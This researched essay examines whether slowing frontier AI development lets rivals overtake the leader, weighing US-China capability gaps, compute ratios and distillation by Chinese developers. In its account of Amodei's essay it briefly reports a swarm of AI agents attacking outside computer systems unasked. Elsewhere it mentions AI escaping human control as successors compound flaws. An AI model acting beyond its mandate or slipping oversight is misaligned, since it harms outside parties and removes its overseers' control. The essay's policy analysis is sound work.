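# Does the "if we slow down, others will overtake us" argument hold up?

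## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

"If we slow down, others will overtake us" is an argument against slowing the development of advanced AI without a promise that rivals will do the same. Companies use it to explain why they cannot slow down alone, and governments use it to explain why they will not make their companies slow down. Many people who make the argument accept that the technology is dangerous. They argue that if a careful developer held back, a less careful one would take the lead and the danger would remain.

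The argument is older than today's AI systems. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on US AI policy, recounts that concern about falling behind China in technology also played a part in American debates on privacy rules and on breaking up the large technology companies. The argument became central to AI politics in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the US company that makes the Claude models), called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him, but President Trump did not.

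### How companies build and release a frontier model

A frontier developer builds models at or near the limit of what AI can do. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

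Training is a long computation that adjusts the model's internal settings until its outputs improve. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge amount of text, most of it from the internet. In post-training, it learns from specialised data and from practice tasks, such as programming problems that a test can mark right or wrong. Both stages use compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Anthropic, in a May 2026 paper on the United States and China, calls compute "the most important ingredient" of frontier models. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026.

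A company can finish a model and not release it for months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often do this. Staff use the model in the meantime, so it may be speeding up work on the next one before the public can use it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with a model named Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

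Once a company releases a model, its competitors can learn from it. One way is distillation, in which a developer gives someone else's model many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the outputs. Distillation is a form of fast-following, which means progressing more cheaply by using what the leader has already shown, sold, published or leaked. ChinaTalk compares the follower to a cyclist who rides behind another and meets less wind. A follower can also copy methods that the leader has shown to work, buy training data once the price has dropped, or steal secrets.

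Recursive self-improvement is the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June that the industry had not reached it. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, while people still chose most of the goals. By September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process "is starting to happen" across the industry. If it goes further, a pause of the same length could put a company further behind. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, gives the example of OpenAI, whose competitors would gain about a month if it paused for a month today. If a competitor's AI could do all of the research, with thousands of copies working around the clock, the same pause might set OpenAI back several months. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that nobody has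 observed this.

### The five premises

The conclusion is that a leader should not slow down alone. It rests on five premises.

1. The lead is small. The lead is the time, in months, between the leader's reaching a level of capability and the follower's reaching it. If it is in fact large, the leader can spend part of it on caution and still be in front.
2. The follower will not slow when the leader does. If the follower in fact depends on the leader's models and methods, it loses speed as well, and the gap closes slowly or stays as it is.
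3. Being overtaken does great harm. If it does not, a leader who slows down gives up money and prestige, which is a poor reason to run a serious risk.
4. Caution costs speed. The name for this cost is the safety tax. If the tax is close to zero, a developer can be careful at full speed, and the argument applies only to outright slowdowns.
5. Rivals will not match the restraint. If they will, everyone slows together and the order of the runners stays the same.

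How long the leader can delay before the follower catches up depends on the size of the lead and how much the follower relies on the leader's progress. If the leader is *L* months ahead and delays its work by *T* months, and the follower loses a fraction *f* of each month of delay, the remaining lead is *L* − (1 − *f*)*T*. The follower therefore draws level when *T* = *L*/(1 − *f*). If the follower is fully independent, *f* = 0 and it catches up after a delay of *L* months. At *f* = ½, it takes twice as long. In the 80,000 Hours case, where the rival's automated research does several months of work in one, *f* is negative and the follower catches up in less than *L* months.

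The harm in premise 3 can be of two kinds. The new leader could be careless, taking fewer precautions and building a system that causes an accident or escapes control. It could also misuse its power, for instance if a government turned AI against its neighbours or its own population. A company that warns about a rival usually means carelessness. Warnings about China are much more about the misuse of power, and they would mostly still apply if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones.

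### Four versions that speakers run together

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from two questions that speakers leave open: who is racing, and what exactly would slow down.

For companies, the stakes are commercial as well as moral. A company that holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so every company may want a slowdown but be unwilling to go first. Because of this worry, some companies' safety rules let them relax a safeguard if a competitor does without it. A government can end this deadlock, at least within its borders, with a rule that binds every company at once.

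No authority stands above countries, so the United States and China would have to agree to slow down and then check on each other. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. There is also little trust between them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

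Evidence about the race between countries does not settle the one between companies, or vice versa. If Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI might well take the lead, and the American lead over China would hardly change. If every American developer slowed down by the same amount, their order would stay the same, but the lead over China would shrink. A long Chinese lag therefore makes a national slowdown less risky, but it does not keep a single company from being overtaken by a competitor a few weeks behind.

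A development slowdown means building more capable models at less than full speed, for example under a limit on compute or on the use of AI in AI research. A release delay means that the company keeps building but holds finished models back for longer, perhaps to test them. The two affect followers differently. ChinaTalk gives an example in which fast-following is worth about six months of progress to Chinese developers, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. The Chinese developers would then go without roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two sides may barely change. But a release delay doesn't slow the leader's internal progress, so it does little about dangers that arise inside the laboratory.

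### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of the argument in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote, "Every month of lead will matter for safety too". He reasoned that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution, so a country that wanted time for safety should first get well ahead.

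Favaro and Clark make the argument more hesitantly in Anthropic's June 2026 paper. They write that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing, but that one which "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. One laboratory could pause immediately, they say, but this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would only change who is in front. A joint pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, a way for each to verify that the others have stopped, and agreed rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if such a system existed and others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The argument thus rests almost entirely on the premise that rivals will not match restraint, which Favaro and Clark treat as something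 people could change.

In the same month David Sacks, until recently the White House "AI czar", made the national version of the case to argue against regulation in Washington. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that he put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said that every month counts.

Amodei's September essay uses the same constraint to set a limit on how much to slow. His reasons for slowing are AI's growing role in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. However, he argues that democracies can slow down only as far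 as their companies' head start on authoritarian states, above all China, allows. If American developers give up more time than that, he writes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". This treats the follower as fully independent, the case *f* = 0 above. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but said in the same passage that the industry had to slow down enough to steer safely.

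The politicians' statements were shorter. Asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins" (Republic World, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*). His answer gave only premise 3 of the argument. The same day, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that "China will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and added that companies were free to act: "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

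Sacks had by then said something similar. In a post quoted at length in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", since their two companies were setting the pace. He added that slowing down was good business, because a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to large liability claims and customers prefer predictable products. So he doubted that caution costs much, at least for companies.

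These positions are hard to reconcile with the China argument. If only a few months' lead protects the country, a voluntary slowdown by the two leading companies would use up as much of that lead as a compulsory one. Sacks and Johnson could answer that a company can reverse its own decision in a day, whereas a law is slow to repeal and binds everyone. That is a reasonable objection to a particular kind of regulation, but it is a different argument from the one about being overtaken.

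Some have also questioned the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks suspected a bid for rules that would protect the leading companies' position. These points don't show that the argument is false, but they are reasons to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

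### Who rejects it

One camp holds that the leader can slow down and stay ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute or on automated research would take away a sizable part of the lead over China but not all of it, and that release delays might even widen the gap. On that view, the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with Beijing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reached a similar position in November 2025. It put the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and still growing, and judged the cost of safety rules too small to matter by comparison.

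Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that people base the argument on numbers at all. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down. Qian asked them how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Many of the usual signs of Chinese strength have little bearing on a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. If no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent objection to regulating speed. This is a strong point against the way people use premise 1, though it doesn't show how large the lead is.

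Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenges premise 3 instead. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal advantage in one model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

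The other camp thinks only a full stop would be enough. Alberto lists this among the responses to Amodei's essay. The closest proposal in politics is Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, which Sacks summed up as "shut it all down". Dnews' *«Όποιος κερδίσει την AI, κερδίζει τα πάντα»* reported that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed the proposal in September and warned that the technology was advancing faster than safety practice.

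The overtaking argument compares a world in which a careful developer arrives first with one in which a careless developer does. The case for a stop is that if nobody knows how to keep control of a system much more capable than people, both worlds end the same way and the lead is worth nothing. Bauschard, who does not advocate stopping, asks why we should assume that the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength. Anthropic itself describes a future in which small flaws compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. Some experts whom 80,000 Hours describes also think that safety checks on finished models may come too late, because by then the dangerous model exists and someone could steal it.

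The overtaking argument applies directly to a stop by one company, so this camp needs rivals to stop too, and Anthropic's list of conditions shows how much that would take. However, the leaders created part of the obstacle themselves. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that the safety standard it hopes to spread in return is "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He differs from the advocates of a stop in one belief, that AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

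## How far ahead is the leader?

Researchers measure the lead by comparing when each side first reached the same score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A single benchmark covers a narrow skill and no longer distinguishes the best models once they all score near 100%, so broader measurements combine many benchmarks into one scale.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The method comes from exam statistics, as the blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each benchmark has a difficulty (the capability at which a model would score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores respond to capability). A statistical fit finds the capability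 that best predicts all of a model's results, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they took different tests.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, scores 144.03. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scores 145.26. Judging by this pair, China reached the American level four months later. However, Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap, at about 142 to 146 for Gemini and 142 to 148 for Qwen. Qwen may therefore have been the weaker model, in which case the lag was longer.

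The gap also depends on when it is measured. The next Chinese flagships, Qwen3-Max in September, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December, all scored about 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed on 16 April. A measurement on 1 December 2025 would therefore have shown a gap of at least seven and a half months instead of four. The lag grows until the follower releases a better model, then drops, so an average is more informative than a single measurement. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14.

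These figures measure how long ago the United States had what China has now. A leader considering a slowdown needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. This is the *L* in the formula for catching up, and nobody can observe it in advance. scaling01 estimated both in July 2026. The best Chinese model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the first measure. On the second, the Chinese trend line would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after that model's release. The separate trend lines of two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, would reach it in late December 2026, eight to nine months after the release. The forecast depends on many assumptions, including a score for Mythos Preview converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. But if it is even roughly right, the figures usually quoted understate how much time the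 leader has.

### Estimates of the Chinese lag

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, weighted the fields equally and committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model had matched American models that were only two months old.

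The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek had left out. In competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96 to 97%, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

Two months later the lag was shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on cyber tasks. Those are lags of about six months overall and four months on cyber tasks.

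CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing governments, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. But tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support its cyber result. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI then had the models attack simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these attacks as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

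Strictly, AISI compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Both of the open models in its published comparison were Chinese.

In July 2026 many people concluded that the US had lost its lead in AI, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model ranked above the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages, according to the evaluator Arena. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model this close to the best American ones for at least another six months.

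Kimi K3's results on wider tests were less dramatic. scaling01 put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, but that index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months above comes from the model's preliminary score on the Epoch index. Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that this score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The gap was plain in security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It also failed to run its own code on a target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average.

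By late November the Artificial Analysis index showed a wide gap, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the gap came from tests newly added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the long-run average gap.

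### Gaps between American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to each other, and the lead moves between them. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score from OpenAI at the end of March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 about two weeks later. Google led again in November with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. Three weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came within two points of that score, a gap well inside the margin of error.

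Some gaps are longer. By Epoch AI's scores, xAI's Grok 4 passed o3 after slightly less than three months, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5 after three and a half. Anthropic then quickly caught up, and its Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits, while GPT-5.5 was somewhat ahead at hacking puzzles.

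So a company that stops for three months can expect to lose first place, and one that stops for three weeks might. The premise that the lead is small is much better supported for companies than for countries. It could weaken if one company pulled away. In July, scaling01 found that Anthropic's score was rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14, although Anthropic's rate falls to 18 if the estimated score for Mythos Preview is excluded.

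### Biases in both directions

Release dates make the American lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the official launch. Chinese developers tend to release their models quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. The two-month figure is one analyst's judgement, since no outsider knows what each company is running internally. This also makes it hard to compare American companies with each other.

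Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks or publish only the results that suit them. SPAR (2026), a student research project, compared 194 self-reported scores with independent ones and found that the developers' figures were five percentage points higher on average. The gap did not differ significantly between Chinese and American developers. DeepSeek's choice of tests seems to have mattered more than any inflation of its scores, because CAISI reproduced the company's result on the science benchmark it checked.

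Other choices make the Chinese lag look longer. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Small details can affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose. CAISI also switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models. This is the right way to measure what a developer has, but ordinary customers get a more restricted product, so the gap between the two sides' public products is narrower.

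The gap differs between fields, and SPAR found that its measured size varied almost fivefold with the choice of metric. Kimi K3 could not match the best American models at exploits, but scaling01 places it level with Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run efficiently on chips. That result may matter more than a general average in a debate about AI that speeds up AI research, although such research also needs many other skills.

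### The lead in compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research. Parrack puts the compute ratio at 9 to 1. ChinaTalk cites a figure of about 16 to 1 from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

The ratio of 9 compares national totals. Parrack uses it to calculate that if China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China: (9 − ½) ÷ ½ = 17. IFP's ratio of 16 instead compares the compute available to the top American AI laboratories with that available to the Chinese ones, including chips that the Chinese rent abroad. Counting rented chips lowers IFP's ratio, so they cannot explain why it is the higher of the two. A more likely reason is that American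 AI developers control a larger share of their country's chips than Chinese developers do of theirs. Some of the difference may also be ordinary disagreement between two estimates. 80,000 Hours uses the 16 more loosely, as the ratio between the two countries.

80,000 Hours also gives a ratio of about 50 to 1 for the computing power that each country makes. This ratio is so much higher because China gets most of its AI compute from American chips. Chinese companies buy some legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in foreign data centres, above all in Malaysia and Singapore. The 50 to 1 ratio is a rough guide to how far the balance could shift if China could no longer get American chips in these ways. The US has since tightened the rules on renting, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips.

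The advantage is much smaller between individual laboratories. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research also does not speed up in proportion to compute, because researchers cannot run all of their work in parallel. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research perhaps 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

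The lead would shrink further if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed almost exactly this up to 2027, along with poor enforcement of chip controls, and still projected that the United States would be ahead in compute.

The lead in models also seems smaller than the ratios would predict. IFP estimates that a 16-to-1 advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, twice what the benchmarks show, and attributes the difference to distillation.

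### Has the lead grown or shrunk since 2023?

The answer depends on the measure. On AISI's cyber tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months, but in 2026 the lag was down to 4 to 7 months. AISI warns that the lag may not stay this short, because open models had yet to match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In May, CAISI's chart showed the gap widening across all fields, while the Artificial Analysis index, as The Decoder pointed out, showed a fairly constant gap.

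Comparisons of open and closed models also disagree. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds that open models' lag behind closed ones fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months, and its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months. These comparisons are an imperfect substitute for comparing countries, since some Chinese developers keep their best models closed.

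The strongest claim that the gap is closing comes from Bloomberg Intelligence. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports the firm's finding that the gap on the LiveBench benchmark fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. DeepSeek scored 81.1 points and Anthropic 83.4, but where the best models score close together near the top of a scale, a two-point difference could mean a lead of a few weeks or many months.

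The broad measures do not show the gap steadily closing, although Qian notes that people have described China as "catching up" throughout. If anything, a lag of the same length now means a larger gap in scores. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, and since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year. At that rate, a seven-month lag amounts to about eight points, compared with little more than four at the old rate.

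## Would the follower keep its speed if the leader slowed?

If every American developer stopped work today and Chinese developers kept their present speed, a seven-month lead would last seven months. But some of that speed comes from using American models, methods and chips. The Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the speedboat in front but never overtakes it. How much they would slow down depends on what they take from the Americans and whether an American slowdown would cut off the supply.

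### What a follower takes from the leader

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, gets the most attention. It appeals to followers because the leader has already done the hard part. A frontier developer has no better model to copy, so it has its own model attempt a task repeatedly until it finds a solution, which uses a great deal of compute. A follower can train on the solutions. DeepSeek did this with its own models, and the Hindustan Times reports that a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Matching a frontier model takes far more data than that.

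Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, the Reuters article as published in The Straits Times, adds that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

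Ideas also spread without access to the leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives examples, including researchers gossiping, changing employers and rebuilding an innovation from public information. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done helps. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories soon had reasoning models.

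Waiting also makes training data cheaper. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, which sellers often offer more widely a few months later. ChinaTalk describes two hypothetical laboratories that are identical except that one waits and buys the same material for a tenth of the price. The laboratory that waits gets the same result from training and can spend the savings elsewhere.

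A spy could also steal research secrets or the model's parameters. Such theft is hard to include in any monthly average, because stealing one frontier model would close most of the gap overnight.

The last channel is chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of next year. Chinese companies rent and smuggle these chips. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits.

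China depends heavily on American chips, but a slowdown at Anthropic or OpenAI would not reduce that dependence. It could even help Chinese buyers, because American customers now buy most of the chips that don't go to China, and they might want fewer if their own developers had to train less. So this dependence is a poor reason to expect China to slow down when American developers did. The argument that it would slow down has to rest on the models, the methods and the data.

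It also matters who slows down. If Anthropic alone held back, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI and Google instead. OpenAI and Google could still learn from each other, and their capabilities are too close to Anthropic's for them to need its results much. If one company slows alone, the safest assumption is therefore that its rivals will keep their full speed. The argument that followers would slow with the leader applies mainly if all the leading American companies slow at once.

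### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most influential estimate of this dependence comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the 16-to-1 compute ratio. According to ChinaTalk, IFP combined that ratio with the past relationship between compute and capabilities to get an expected lead of about 13 months. IFP then used the scarce evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, to estimate that distillation erases about 6.5 months of that lead, or half. 80,000 Hours expresses the same result differently, saying that distillation helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips.

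The figures fit a rule in which each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If China had four times as many chips, that would remove two doublings, or 6.5 months.

This estimate depends heavily on whether 3.25 months is the right rate for converting compute into time. Astral Codex Ten used a rule of thumb that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 16-to-1 advantage should produce a lead of 14 to 29 months. Since the actual gap is about seven months, Chinese developers would have made up between 7 and 22 months, from slightly more than IFP's estimate to over three times as much.

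*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* supports the opposite conclusion. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls sixtyfold in a year, a 16-to-1 compute advantage gives a lead of only about eight months, which is close to the actual gap. A commenter objected that the sixtyfold estimate depended on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The estimate may also include gains that developers who were catching up made by learning from the leader, in which case it cannot show how they would do without that help.

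The choice of ratio matters as much. IFP's 16 to 1 compares groups of laboratories, but a single laboratory trains each model. Parrack's ratio between individual laboratories is 3.5 to 1, which at 3.25 months per doubling gives an expected lead of just under six months. Chinese models are about that far behind, so there would be no difference between the expected and actual lead for distillation to explain.

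The experiments are also a weak basis for the second step. In DeepSeek's test, the student was a small model with a low starting score, and the teacher belonged to the same company. A gain like that is hard to convert into months of progress for a model already near the frontier, whose developer works from a competitor's outputs and may not see the full reasoning.

Other estimates are similar to IFP's, although they may share some of its assumptions. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because IFP counted only distillation. It concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without that benefit. It rejects the idea that Chinese developers make up for scarce chips through efficiency. They have made important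 efficiency discoveries, but a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, and American developers learn from the Chinese discoveries too.

A contribution of several months seems likely, but the estimate of 6.5 months is imprecise. Reasonable changes to the inputs can move it close to zero or well past a year.

### How much copying goes on

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). About 13 million of those exchanges came from MiniMax, which mostly sought Claude's ability to write software on its own, according to ChinaTalk.

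Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million in the same period to Moonshot, and more than 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's total for Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, as more than 3.4 million. These figures add up to about 190 million, almost 12 times the February figure, although better detection may explain some of the increase.

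Some of the copying was indirect. Anthropic found that Chinese developers also bought records of other people's conversations with American models from resellers. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept exchanges for training, while the customers thought a Chinese model was answering. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to help build its training infrastructure and practice environments, so a follower can gain from a leader's released model even without distilling it.

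These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company wants Congress to outlaw the practice. But OpenAI and Google had published their own evidence by March, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reports in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

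The Chinese response has been that distillation is nothing unusual. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common industry technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to doing it covertly and without permission. Whether the distillation was legal matters less to the question of speed than how much the follower learned from it.

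The number of exchanges in a distillation campaign shows little about how much it helped the follower. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the impact of the campaigns disclosed in February "very mixed". It describes most distillation as fairly mundane work in which a developer uses a model to process and clean up existing data, which many models can do. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also argues that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress. It cites the original work in Chinese technical reports, which American researchers recognise as original.

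### Whether the leader can stop it

According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic announced on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before answering and which distillers value most. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. ChinaTalk reports a similar claim from OpenAI, that its safeguards cut the share of attempts in which its own testers could recover hidden reasoning from 54% to less than 1%.

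Nobody outside the companies has confirmed these results. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic's figure comes from internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the protection will last. The protection could also cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times.

Hiding the reasoning helps most when there is little else to copy, as with a mathematics problem whose answer is one number. In programming, customers have to see the code and most of the model's steps, and a follower can run the code to check whether it works. According to ChinaTalk, programming is where Chinese developers have gained most from American models. It is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so hiding the reasoning gives the least protection to the skill that a follower would gain most from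 copying.

If distillation accounts for half of the expected gap, blocking it should make Chinese models fall further behind over the following months. Tom's Hardware cites an expectation that the gap will grow to nine months, from between three and six, and relays a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the new restrictions. Chinese models looked weaker in November, but it is too early to attribute this to the safeguards, because the United States had tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time and the best-known index had changed its tests.

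### How long a lead would last

The effect of dependence is easier to see in an invented example. Let the leader's normal speed be 1, meaning one month of progress per month, and let it slow to *v*. Suppose that a share *k* of the follower's speed depends on the leader's. The follower then slows from 1 to 1 − *k*(1 − *v*). The difference between the two speeds is (1 − *k*)(1 − *v*), so that is how much of the lead disappears each month. A lead of *L* months lasts

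*L* ÷ [(1 − *k*)(1 − *v*)] months.

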